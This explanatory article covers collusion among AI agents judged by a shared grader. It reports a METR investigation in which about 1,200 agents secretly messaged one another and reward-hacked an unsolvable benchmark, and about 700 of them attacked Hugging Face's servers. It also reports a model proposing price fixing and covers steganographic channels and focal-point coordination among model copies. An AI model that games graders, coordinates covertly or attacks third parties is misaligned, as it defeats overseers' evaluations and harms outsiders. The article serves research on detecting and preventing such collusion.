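# Collusion and covert coordination among agents scored by a shared evaluator

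## What is collusion against a shared evaluator?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks with a single automated grader. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were unsolvable because the flaw that the agent had to exploit offered no way into the software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them worked together to get the grader to pass tasks that none of them could solve.

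A shared evaluator is a single grader, reward function or metric that scores several agents. These agents may be able to raise their scores by acting together in ways that the people who set the task did not allow. Economists have long studied a version of this problem in cartels. Among AI systems, it ranges from pricing programs that stop undercutting each other to language models that approve each other's work without checking it. Researchers disagree about where ordinary cooperation ends and collusion begins.

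### Agents, graders and scores

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard textbook definition of an agent as an autonomous entity that perceives an environment and acts to achieve goals. A few lines of code that reset a shop's prices can qualify, and so can a large language model, a program trained to produce text, once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work through many steps on its own.

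An evaluator is whatever turns the agent's work into a score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists three usual kinds of grader: code that runs tests, a second language model that applies a rubric, and human experts. For a pricing program, the evaluator is profit. A grader may look at the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, or at the outcome, the state of things when the agent stops. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

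The score only stands in for the intended goal, meaning whatever the designers wanted it to measure, and the two can come apart in either direction. A grader that read nothing but the last line of the transcript would pass an agent that had booked no flight. In the opposite direction, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy of one flight-booking test, came up with a better solution for the customer, and failed the test as written. Raising the score without serving the intended goal is called reward hacking. On the unsolvable ExploitGym tasks, reward hacking was the only way to pass. (Anthropic's guide warns that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the likeliest explanation is a broken task.)

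Scores affect what agents do in two ways. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so that conduct which scored well becomes more likely. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces successful cheating as readily as honest work. Scores can also change an agent's behavior within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. The agent reads feedback on its earlier attempts and writes notes to itself, and the text that accumulates in its memory changes what it does next. *PROVE* (2026) describes agents that check one another's work and, through private reflections on past rounds, drift toward accepting it without evidence. The July agents likewise built up their joint effort over a few days of running. METR did not investigate how their earlier training had disposed them to it.

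### Joint, separate and relative scoring

Designers can score a group of agents in three ways. Joint scoring gives the whole group one score. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several agents can fail, gives the example of two teammates who win a prize together or not at all. Separate scoring gives each agent its own score from the same grader, as when a teacher marks every exam against one answer key and any number of pupils can get full marks. ExploitGym used separate scoring. Relative scoring bases an agent's score on its rank or its distance from the group average, as in a contest with a single prize. A grader that picks the better of two answers, a method on Anthropic's list, also scores relatively.

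The survey points out that teammates under a joint score prefer exactly the same outcomes, whereas two contestants for one prize have only symmetrical goals, since each prefers a different winner. This matters for collusion because what an agent loses by helping another depends on how they are scored. A pupil who passes answers around an exam loses no marks by it if each paper is marked separately, but a contestant who helps a rival toward the only prize reduces their own chance of winning it.

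### A definition and four cases

The same survey acknowledges that collusion has no universal definition, and defines it broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) is a little more specific, describing agents that coordinate in ways that deviate from the system designer's intended rules. For agents with a shared evaluator, collusion can be defined more narrowly as coordination that raises the agents' scores or profits in a way that the designers or the rules do not allow, at the expense of the intended goal or of third parties. Coordination here means that each agent's actions depend on what the others do, or on what it can expect them to do.

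Permitted teamwork is not collusion, even when it raises the agents' score. Suppose several coding agents build one program, split the files between them and tell each other which tests failed. The designers asked for this coordination, and it makes the program better. The agents would be colluding if they agreed to approve each other's untested code. Teamwork and collusion can look similar, as Nakamura and colleagues show with two messages from a simulated school, each sent from one agent to another on a private channel. In the first, the agent claims the job of copying posters and suggests that the other take a different one so they don't duplicate work. The second, which the researchers had prompted, comes at the group's expense, because the agent proposes nudging the others toward the heavy poster work while it plays a prank on the teacher.

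Suppose two agents with no contact each discover the same flaw in the grader. Both scores go up, the intended goal suffers, and the designers would object. Each agent is reward hacking, but they are not colluding, because neither agent's conduct depends on the other's. Such coincidences are to be expected among copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes in a footnote that two decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through explicit communication. The July agents started out in roughly this position. METR found that many of them, usually ones with an impossible task, were already looking for a way to cheat when they noticed other agents running alongside them. They began colluding when they pooled their findings. An outsider who sees only the scores might not be able to tell collusion from coincidence, so researchers have developed statistical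 tests to distinguish them.

The third case is harder. Two shops let programs set their prices, and both programs charge a supracompetitive price, one above the level that independent competition would produce. The programs are coordinating if each holds its price because past cuts brought cuts in reply, even if they have never communicated. They are not coordinating if each reached its price through some quirk of its own learning and would keep it whatever the other charged. By the definition above, programs that coordinate in this way are colluding at their customers' expense. The definition's clause about rules is difficult to apply here because existing competition law may not reach such conduct, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes. The "rule" that the programs break may be only the expectation of competition on which a market depends.

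The last form of collusion is sharing answers on a test that each agent was supposed to take alone. This is collusion even if every answer is correct, because the test was designed to measure what one agent can do by itself, and the score no longer measures that. METR found this behaviour too, though it seems much less serious than an attack on another company. Some agents on the message board cooperated without permission to find the intended solutions, and agents that had received the identical task sometimes formed teams.

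### Three forms of coordination

The second pair of shops shows tacit coordination, which agents reach by observing and responding to each other's actions, without messages. A second form is division of labour, in which agents split up the work of defeating the grader. In July one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran what METR's investigators call self-risking experiments, in which an agent risks failing its own task to gain information for the others. The third form is covert communication, in which agents exchange messages whose existence or meaning the overseer cannot see. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text is called steganography, and Motwani and colleagues reserve the term "secret collusion" for agents that collude through channels of this sort.

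Each of these can occur without the other two. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a report from the testing company Andon Labs that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to rival agents. The account mentions no hidden message or shared workload. Openness can even help agents collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) counts continuous price signals, shared memory and persistent chat among the features highly conducive to collusion, and all of these can operate in full view. Dividing the work doesn't strictly require messages either, since agents that can all see a log of past attempts could each pick an untried approach.

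Agents may discuss collusion in hidden messages without acting on it. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents that planned in text to collude often then chose non-collusive actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". An overseer who reads only the messages will therefore raise some false alarms, but ignoring the messages will mean missing plans that are about to succeed.

It is not always clear what counts as a message. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that the line between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for agents whose communication is very unlike human speech. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, count even observing another agent's past actions as communication. The two shops are communicating under that definition but not under the more common one, so "collusion requires communication"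 means something different under each.

### Intent or effect?

Rose and colleagues report a common definition of collusion with three components: a secret agreement to break the rules, an intention to work together for mutual benefit, and a benefit that comes at someone else's expense. The first two components are still disputed.

The argument for including secrecy and intention in the definition of collusion is that without them the word becomes a term of abuse. The title of a LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, expresses this worry, and a reply to the post defines collusion as a secret agreement. By this definition, agents that divide up a large coding task and would happily tell an outsider about it are cooperating, while agents that do so on a board they want to keep secret are colluding. The reply also considers a monitor that has learned something unflattering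 about an agent and must decide whether to tell a man called Bob. The monitor cooperates with someone either way, but staying quiet is collusion against Bob, while reporting is not collusion against the agent as long as the monitor tells the agent what it is doing. Secrecy distinguishes these cases in a way that disapproval alone could not. Intention similarly distinguishes a plan from a coincidence.

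By contrast, Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) drop both requirements in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. According to Rose and colleagues, they do so because the harm exists whether or not the agents act secretly, and because a definition should not have to assume that an artificial system has intentions. Their definition compares two joint policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where a joint policy specifies how every agent behaves. The policy $\pi'$ is weakly collusive relative to $\pi$ if every colluder $j$ does better under it, $U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)$, and every victim $i$ does worse, $U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)$. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both policies are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. Motwani and colleagues give another reason to leave out intent, which is that optimising for a badly specified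 objective can produce even secret collusion without any intent to deceive. The agents in *PROVE* fit that description because the feedback in their game rewarded accepting work without evidence, and the paper therefore denies that their collusion was a malfunction.

Some definitions do not fit clearly into either camp. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires agents to coordinate "secretly" but also counts coordination that emerges from shared incentives without direct communication. It is unclear what agents would be keeping secret in that case.

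Rose and colleagues define collusion by its effects, but they think Foxabbott and colleagues' definition still relies on intention. Its inequalities presuppose a known utility $U$ for every agent, and it is unclear whether language models have anything so coherent. The inequalities also fit the July case badly, because no agent was worse off. The victim was Hugging Face, an outside company whose servers about 700 of the agents attacked in search of clues about the grader. Rose and colleagues therefore let an external party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful, and say that a group colludes when its members have communicated and then take such actions. Ideally they would also require that the harmful action disappear once the message is removed. Checking this means rerunning events without the message, which is often impossible, so they settle for correlation.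 As a result, two agents that had chatted about something irrelevant and then each cheated on their own might well meet the weaker test.

The measure in *COLOSSEUM* has a similar weakness. It calls a coalition collusive if its choices lower the value of the intended objective by at least $\Delta$ compared with the same system's normal operation. This inequality alone cannot distinguish deliberate collusion from incompetence. Nakamura and colleagues also use a language model to read the conversations.

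Collusion against a shared evaluator is still better defined by effect than by intent, provided that the definition requires coordination and so excludes two agents that cheat independently. A corrupted score misleads a designer who relies on it to the same degree whatever the agents intended. Intent remains useful as evidence when agents leave written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 noted internally that "my pricing coordination worked", and METR could read July agents acknowledging, before they joined the attack, that it was outside their task. Customers also overpay when the colluding agents are simple pricing programs that leave no such notes.

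## When does coordinating against the evaluator pay?

An agent benefits from coordinating against the evaluator when its share of the gain is larger than what it gives up by taking part. Both amounts depend on how the designers score the group and on whether the agents will deal with each other again. Economists who study cartels usually start with the second factor.

### Repeated interaction

Two shops use programs that set prices in rounds. If both programs hold a high price, each shop earns $C = 5$ per round. If one undercuts while the other holds, its shop earns $D = 8$, but only once, because the other program then cuts its price too. Cooperation ends, and each shop earns $N = 3$ in every later round. Undercutting therefore gains a shop 3 in the first round and loses it 2 in every round after that.

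Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the next round, so that a payoff one round away counts $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff today, and a payoff two rounds away $\delta^2$ times as much. It can stand for patience, or simply for the chance that there will be another round. Holding the price for ever is worth $C + \delta C + \delta^2 C + \dots = C/(1-\delta)$. Undercutting is worth $D$ now and $N$ from then on, so holding is at least as good when

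$$\frac{C}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; D + \frac{\delta N}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $C \ge (1-\delta)D + \delta N$, and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

With the shops' figures, the threshold is $3/5 = 0.6$. In their survey of the economics of paying groups, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) use a constraint of the same form for workers who can see each other's effort.

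The condition assumes that the other program notices the price cut at once. If it takes two rounds to respond, the undercutter earns 8 twice, the requirement becomes $\delta^2 \ge 0.6$, and the threshold rises to about 0.77. A known final round is worse for the cartel, because neither program has a reason to hold its price in that round, so neither has a reason to in the round before, and so on back to the start. The condition also shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. Constant undercutting is stable too, at any value of $\delta$, so experiments are needed to find out whether learning programs ever reach the high price.

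Some collusion needs no threat of punishment. In the peer-checking game of *PROVE*, accepting a peer's unsupported work earns more whenever the peer is right more than half the time, whatever the peer does in return. The agents have no temptation to defect, so $\delta$ is irrelevant. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tests whether such behaviour needs the reward. Once two language-model agents have twice accepted each other's work without the complete log that the rules require, the experimenters stop the reward, or wipe the memory of one agent or both. With no reward, $C$, $D$ and $N$ are all equal, so the theory gives the agents no reason to keep colluding. The collusion can persist anyway, which suggests that habit or shared history plays a part alongside calculation.

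### A flaw in the grader as a public good

Once an agent publishes a flaw in the grader, any number of others can exploit it without using it up, at least until the designers notice and fix it. Economists call such a thing a public good and expect too little of it to be provided, because whoever takes on the burden gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose 201 agents each have a 10% chance of passing their own task. One of them can abandon its task to run an experiment on the grader. The experiment has a 20% chance of uncovering a cheat that would raise each of the other 200 agents' chance of passing from 10% to 90%. The experimenter loses 0.1 expected passes, and the others together gain $0.2 \times 200 \times 0.8 = 32$.

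Under joint scoring, the experimenter's score is the group's score, so the experiment is worth running. It raises the expected total by 31.9 passes, or about 0.16 per agent if the designers use the average. It would be worth running even with a single companion, whose expected gain of 0.16 exceeds the experimenter's loss of 0.1. Under separate scoring, the experimenter loses 0.1 however many others benefit, so it has no reason to look for the cheat on their behalf. Separate scoring does much less to discourage sharing, because an agent that stumbles on a cheat loses nothing by passing it on.

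However, an agent would break even if it gave each other agent's pass just 1/320 of the weight of its own. An agent with an unsolvable task loses nothing by running the experiment, because it has no honest chance of passing. This may matter for the July agents, many of which had such tasks, though the reasons they wrote down for running experiments that put themselves at risk are separate evidence.

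Reciprocity can also make up for what an agent loses by experimenting. If two agents take turns and each round brings a new flaw to find, an agent gives up 0.1 now and expects to gain 0.16 from its partner's experiment next round. This is worthwhile when $0.16\,\delta \ge 0.1$, or $\delta \ge 0.625$. In a rota of 201 agents, each member benefits from 200 experiments for every one it runs, and the threshold falls to about 0.38. That figure assumes that one refusal ends the rota for everybody, which is implausible in a group where nobody can keep track of 200 others.

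Training on separate scores would probably teach agents to use tips more readily than to produce them. The algorithm would reinforce the runs that read the tip and passed, but not the run that gave something up to produce it.

Economists first worried about joint scoring for a different reason, the free riding that Holmstrom (1982) analyzes in *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Suppose $n$ workers produce an output $x$ and the employer sees only the total. In lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, Border writes each worker's pay as a share $s_i(x)$ and requires the shares to add up to exactly $x$. A worker makes the efficient effort only if they collect the whole value of any extra output, which means $s_i'(x) = 1$. But if the shares add up to $x$, their slopes add up to 1, and with two or more workers they cannot all equal 1. Ten workers who split the proceeds evenly each collect a tenth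 of what their extra effort produces, so they all work too little.

Holmstrom's solution is a principal, the party the team works for, who can break the balance by paying everyone in full if output reaches a target and keeping the money if it does not. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that this does not generally work when the workers dislike risk, and analyses a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one of them after a bad result.

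A grader can give the full group score to every one of 201 agents because a score, unlike pay, doesn't have to be divided among them. The dilution of incentives that Holmstrom described, where each worker receives only a share of what their effort adds, therefore need not occur. This gives each agent a stronger incentive to do honest work for the group and, for the same reason, to find ways for the group to cheat. Among human workers, free riding would reduce both kinds of effort.

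Agents that are scored jointly can still have partly different interests, because designers may also credit parts of the joint reward to individuals. Nakamura and colleagues built environments with this kind of scoring and gave two of the agents a private channel, without instructing them to collude. The channel alone changed how well the pair did relative to the other agents.

### Relative scoring in training

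Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a relative score even when the grader marks every answer separately. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known version, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model answers the same question many times, 64 in that paper's own training. A grader gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage,

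$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four runs on one task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful run has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each, before division by the standard deviation. If the successful run shares its answer and all four score 1, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0. The formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero.

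Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what happens in between. If $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the size of the training update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of four this gives:

| Runs that pass | Advantage of a passing run, unscaled | Advantage of a passing run, scaled | Relative size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
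| 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A run that finds a cheat reduces its own advantage each time it helps another run. But the total update is largest when half the group passes, so a cheat shared with one other run shapes the model more strongly than one its finder keeps. The group stops changing the model only when every run has the cheat.

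With a zero advantage, training stops reinforcing the shared cheat but does not remove it. Unanimity does not suggest collusion, because easy and impossible questions often produce it too. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous on a large collection of mathematics problems. Two popular variants of the algorithm, one that drops the division and one that discards unanimous groups, also provide no training signal when all runs pass. A designer who does not want to waste those groups can add artificial failures to them, a method that *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses. By its formula, adding one failure to a group of four passing runs would give each passing run an advantage of about 0.45, and training would reinforce the shared answer again.

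Sharing a cheat lowers the finder's advantage only if the recipient is in the same group, and GRPO groups runs by question. If the finder shares its cheat with a run on a different task, its own group's scores are still 1, 0, 0, 0 and its advantage is still 0.75, so it loses nothing by sharing, as under separate scoring. The recipient gains 0.75 if it is the only one of its four to pass, so training reinforces acting on the tip. Two runs on different tasks could therefore trade cheats and both gain, while lowering the advantages of other runs on their tasks.

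Training would not necessarily reward sharing. GRPO in its basic form gives every piece of text in a run the same advantage, so a message to another task's run would get some credit whenever the sender passed. If sending it made no difference to the sender's score, that accidental credit should average out over many runs. All of this is derived from published formulas and is not a finding about how OpenAI or any other laboratory trains its agents.

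### Collusion in contests

Fleckinger and colleagues conclude that, among people, competitive schemes are the most prone to collusion. A whole group of contestants can gain by agreeing to try less hard. GRPO's arithmetic might suggest that relative scoring protects against collusion, but it applies to a different act, in which a contestant gives a rival the answer and loses by doing so.

In their model, two workers each choose whether to make an effort, and the employer pays a bonus only to a worker who succeeds while the other fails. Suppose that effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, and that the two results are independent. A bonus of 6.25 is just enough to make each work when the other does, and gives each an expected payoff of 0.5, net of effort. Both would be better off agreeing to slack off, which would give each an expected 1.0, but a worker who breaks the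 agreement and makes an effort can expect 2.0.

This is the shops' problem again, with $C = 1$, $D = 2$ and $N = 0.5$, and the pact can last without side payments if $\delta$ is at least two thirds. If the workers can make side payments, the winner can compensate the loser, so they need not rely on future rounds. To make joint slacking unattractive, the employer would have to double the bonus to 12.5.

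The survey also reports a field study by Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, in which a fruit farm moved from competitive to independent pay and the average worker's productivity rose by 50%. They concluded that under the old scheme workers had watched one another and enforced a slower pace. This is good evidence that people collude against a relative score when they meet every day. The finding is hard to apply to GRPO, where four runs that all fail gain nothing. It applies better when a grader must choose between two answers, because one of them wins however poor both are.

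Contestants can also get ahead by harming rivals. In *Cleanup*, one of the games in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), four agents collect apples and can freeze a neighbour for five steps. When two of them had a secret tool for sharing observations, the other two agents' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The colluders' own average went from 6.79 to 5.87, a change that was not statistically significant, so they gained nothing in their own scores. But if they had been scored relative to the group average, their lead would have grown from about 0.6 to about 2.8.

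Fleckinger and colleagues recommend joint scoring where agents are likely to collude, because workers who share a bonus for success will push each other to succeed. They cite Continental Airlines, where performance rose after the company introduced collective incentives and employees began to monitor one another. But the advice assumes, as these models do, that workers can withhold effort but cannot fake the result, so whatever raises their joint pay also serves the employer. When agents can fool the grader, that assumption fails, and they may push each other to fool it.

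### Copies of one model

The agents discussed so far have needed a threat, a promise or a common score to coordinate. Copies of one model may need none of these, because they tend to reason alike and do the same thing when given similar instructions and a similar history.

Suppose the programs in the two-shop example meet only once, and a program that holds the high price while the other undercuts earns 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the other program, a copy, makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's expects $5q$ from holding and $3q + 8(1-q)$ from undercutting, so holding is better when $q$ is above 0.8. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. A critic would say that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's, and that undercutting earns 3 more whatever the copy does. The disagreement matters less here than it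 might seem, because two copies that reason identically will make the same choice whether or not either has a theory about it, though that choice may just as well be to undercut.

Copies with the same weights may hold the price or undercut each other, depending partly on how developers select models. If each copy holds the price with probability $x$, independently of the other, the average payoff is $3 + 2x$. A developer who compared whole models by how well their copies scored together would therefore pick the more cooperative one. An algorithm that reinforces each run by its own score would push towards undercutting, because no single run gains by holding the price.

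Copies of a model have a firmer advantage in making the same choice without discussing it. Suppose two agents must independently pick the same one of ten places to leave a note. If they choose at random, they match 10% of the time. If they are copies of a model that picks one particular place 80% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, they match about 64% of the time. The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out like this a focal point. People rely on shared culture to find one, whereas copies share their training and so are likely to settle on the same file name, price or way of dividing a list. A copy that leaves a note where it expects other copies to look is coordinating with them, even without a prior agreement.

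The same similarity makes it harder for agents to divide work. Two copies with identical instructions may both try the same experiment first, so they need a distinguishing feature, such as an assigned number, to split up the work. Differences in task, memory and random sampling help them do this and also make them less predictable to each other.

### Collusion with the supervisor

Sometimes the evaluator is one of the colluders. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied a hierarchy with a principal who wants the work done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who sees things the principal cannot. In his example, a worker makes parts and an engineer samples them for faults. If the principal can observe every payment, he can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then has no reason to lie and reports the faults, and the principal can set the worker's pay accordingly.

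The solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The worker's pay falls with every reported fault, so the two can agree that the engineer will report fewer faults and then share the money saved. In the extreme case where the principal sees nothing but delivery, the engineer's report becomes worthless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole adds that if some outcome reflects the true quality, the principal can recover some of the loss by tying the engineer's pay to it. He expects most hidden rewards to be favours rather than money, and cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly sided with their workers against the foremen's own superiors.

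Tirole's model applies directly when language models grade one another. It applies less well to an automated test like ExploitGym's grader. Agents can exploit mistakes in the test, but they can't influence it with favours because it has no interests.

The obvious difference between these models and groups of AI agents is that the agents earn no wages. An agent that passes a test cannot give half of its pass to another, which rules out the side payments on which much of the theory relies. This is not reassuring, because Fleckinger and colleagues treat formal side payments largely as shorthand for what repeated dealings can achieve. Agents can also share answers without losing them, whereas a bribe leaves the payer poorer. The lack of wages may hinder the overseer more than the agents, since a scheme that rewards agents for reporting each other needs something that motivates them.

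Effort is another weak point in the comparison. Workers in these models collude to do less because work is unpleasant. It is unclear whether a language model has any similar reason to avoid work, apart from limits on its time and computation, and the July agents put a great deal of work into defeating their grader.

Tirole's account of long relationships applies only partly to AI agents. He argues that such relationships help coalitions enforce their bargains, and that this explains why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. A developer can go further and wipe an agent's memory after every task, so that the agent has no future rounds to consider and $\delta$ falls to zero. But while a new auditor has different habits and no ties to the staff, a fresh copy of the same model has the same dispositions as its predecessor and may look for other agents in the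 same places.

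## Can learning algorithms coordinate without exchanging messages?

Pricing programs that learn by trial and error can come to keep prices high and punish rivals that undercut them, without exchanging messages. Economists have produced this behaviour in simulated markets, mostly with Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. They disagree about how often punishment sustains the high prices and how often they result from poor learning. Evidence from real markets is scarcer, and the main field study is of German petrol stations.

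### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every state (a situation it may face) and a column for every action it can take. If the program sets prices for a shop, the state might be the prices that the shop and its rival charged in the last round, and the action is the shop's next price. The cell $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit, with later rounds discounted, that the program will earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then takes the best action in every later round. The program starts with no information about the shop's customers or rival, so its first estimates are little better than guesses.

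In each round the program finds the row for the current state and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. It then observes its profit $\pi$ and the new state $s'$, and revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')\right]$$

The new evidence, in the bracket, is this round's profit plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards that evidence, and $\delta$ is the weight on the next round, as in the two-shop example. Suppose a cell holds 60, the shop earns 5, and the best estimate in the next state is 62. With $\delta = 0.95$ the new evidence is $5 + 58.9 = 63.9$, and with $\alpha = 0.15$ the estimate rises to about 60.6. Q-learning is slow because each update changes only one cell.

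A program that always picked the price with the highest estimate might never try one that would earn more. It therefore has to experiment, commonly by choosing a price at random with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$. Every choice is random at first. If $\beta$ is four millionths, the probability of a random choice is still 67% after 100,000 rounds, but only about 2% after a million.

Under certain conditions, Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment. No such general proof exists for two learners, because each faces a rival that is also changing. They might never settle on a policy, or might settle on a bad one, and the only way to find out is to run them.

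### Two learners in one market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this with two firms that each sell one product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy from one firm, from the other, or not at all. The share who buy product 1 is

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}.$$

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 stands for the product's quality, the 0.25 for how weakly customers react to price differences, and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. A firm that cuts its price wins customers from its rival and some who would otherwise have bought nothing.

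If each firm picks its best reply to the other and ignores the future, both charge about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. By the formula, when the price goes from the competitive to the monopoly level, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%, but each firm's profit per potential customer rises from 0.2229 to 0.3375.

The programs could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive level, to 1.97, just above the monopoly level. Each program remembered only the two prices from the last round, so it had 225 possible states and, with 15 prices to choose from in each, a table of 3,375 cells. It weighted profit in the next round at 0.95 times profit in the current round.

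To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compare the average profit per firm, $\bar\pi$, with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

An index of 0 means competition and an index of 1 means that the firms do as well as a monopolist. Suppose both settle on the tenth price of the grid, just under 1.78. Each then earns 0.3223, so

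$$\Delta = \frac{0.3223 - 0.2229}{0.3375 - 0.2229} = \frac{0.0994}{0.1146} \approx 0.87.$$

The price is only two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but the firms already collect 87% of the possible extra profit, because profit changes very little near the monopoly price. A high Δ therefore does not show that firms charge the monopoly price.

The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, running 1,000 separate sessions for each. A session ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all sessions reached that point. The average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. The researchers then studied one combination more closely, with $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$, which had an average Δ of 0.85. Only 28% of its sessions ended with both firms charging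 the same constant price. In the others, the two prices differed or cycled over two or more rounds.

They then changed the market, one feature at a time:

| Change to the market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| One firm's costs are half the other's | 0.76 |
| Demand swings widely at random | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| A firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

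Part of the decline with more firms occurs because the table grows, to over 750,000 cells with four firms, while the amount of experimentation stays the same. With more experimentation, three firms reached about 0.75. Random entry disturbed the programs' strategies the most. Punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

### The forced price cut

None of these figures shows collusion in the usual economic sense. Calvano and colleagues follow Joseph Harrington, who reserves the word for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding rivals that keep prices high and punishing those that cut them. Two programs might also charge too much because neither has learned that a lower price would earn more.

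To tell these apart, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one to make the price cut that would earn it the most in a single round. The other program kept following its learned strategy, and the forced program returned to its own in the next round.

After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price in reply. The first program usually cut its price too, even though it was free to set its price again and had not yet seen its rival react. Both then gradually raised their prices back, and in most cases the price war ended after five to seven rounds. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the original cut was large or small. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

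After a small forced price cut, both prices fell below the cut price in the next round. This is consistent with punishment, since prices that were simply returning to their resting point would not have fallen further. Across the 10,000 combinations, harsher punishment correlated with higher profit (0.76).

These programs can resume cooperation after a price cut, unlike the two shops in the repeated-game example, where one cut ended cooperation for ever. Calvano and colleagues never saw that strategy, and they think experimentation explains why. A program that tries random prices will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident. If neither program could restart cooperation, both would then be stuck at low prices, so the strategies that survive are the ones that can.

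Two controls support this reading. Programs with no memory cannot punish, because they cannot respond to earlier rounds, and their profit was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone would produce. When the researchers lowered the weight on the next round to 0.35, too low for later punishment to outweigh an immediate gain, Δ fell to 0.16.

The forced cut matters more than the price level because it helps distinguish between two explanations for a high price. If a program is overlooking a profitable price cut, it isn't coordinating, and a better program will find the cut, so competition among software suppliers may solve the problem. If the program holds its price because a cut would bring retaliation, the programs are coordinating, and a better program would not gain by cutting the price.

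Epivent and Lambin noticed that the programs also punish a rival that *raises* its price, even though such a rival is only losing customers to them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) reply in a later note, *Algorithmic collusion*, that textbook punishment strategies do this too, but they concede that it is puzzling in programs that learn by trial and error. It suggests that the programs have learned something closer to a rule of cutting the price after any change than to a deliberate policy of deterrence, although the effect on a rival considering a price cut is the same.

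### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

At the midpoint of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its price every five minutes would need about eight years to complete that many rounds, and it would set its prices at random for about a year of that time in total, mostly early on.

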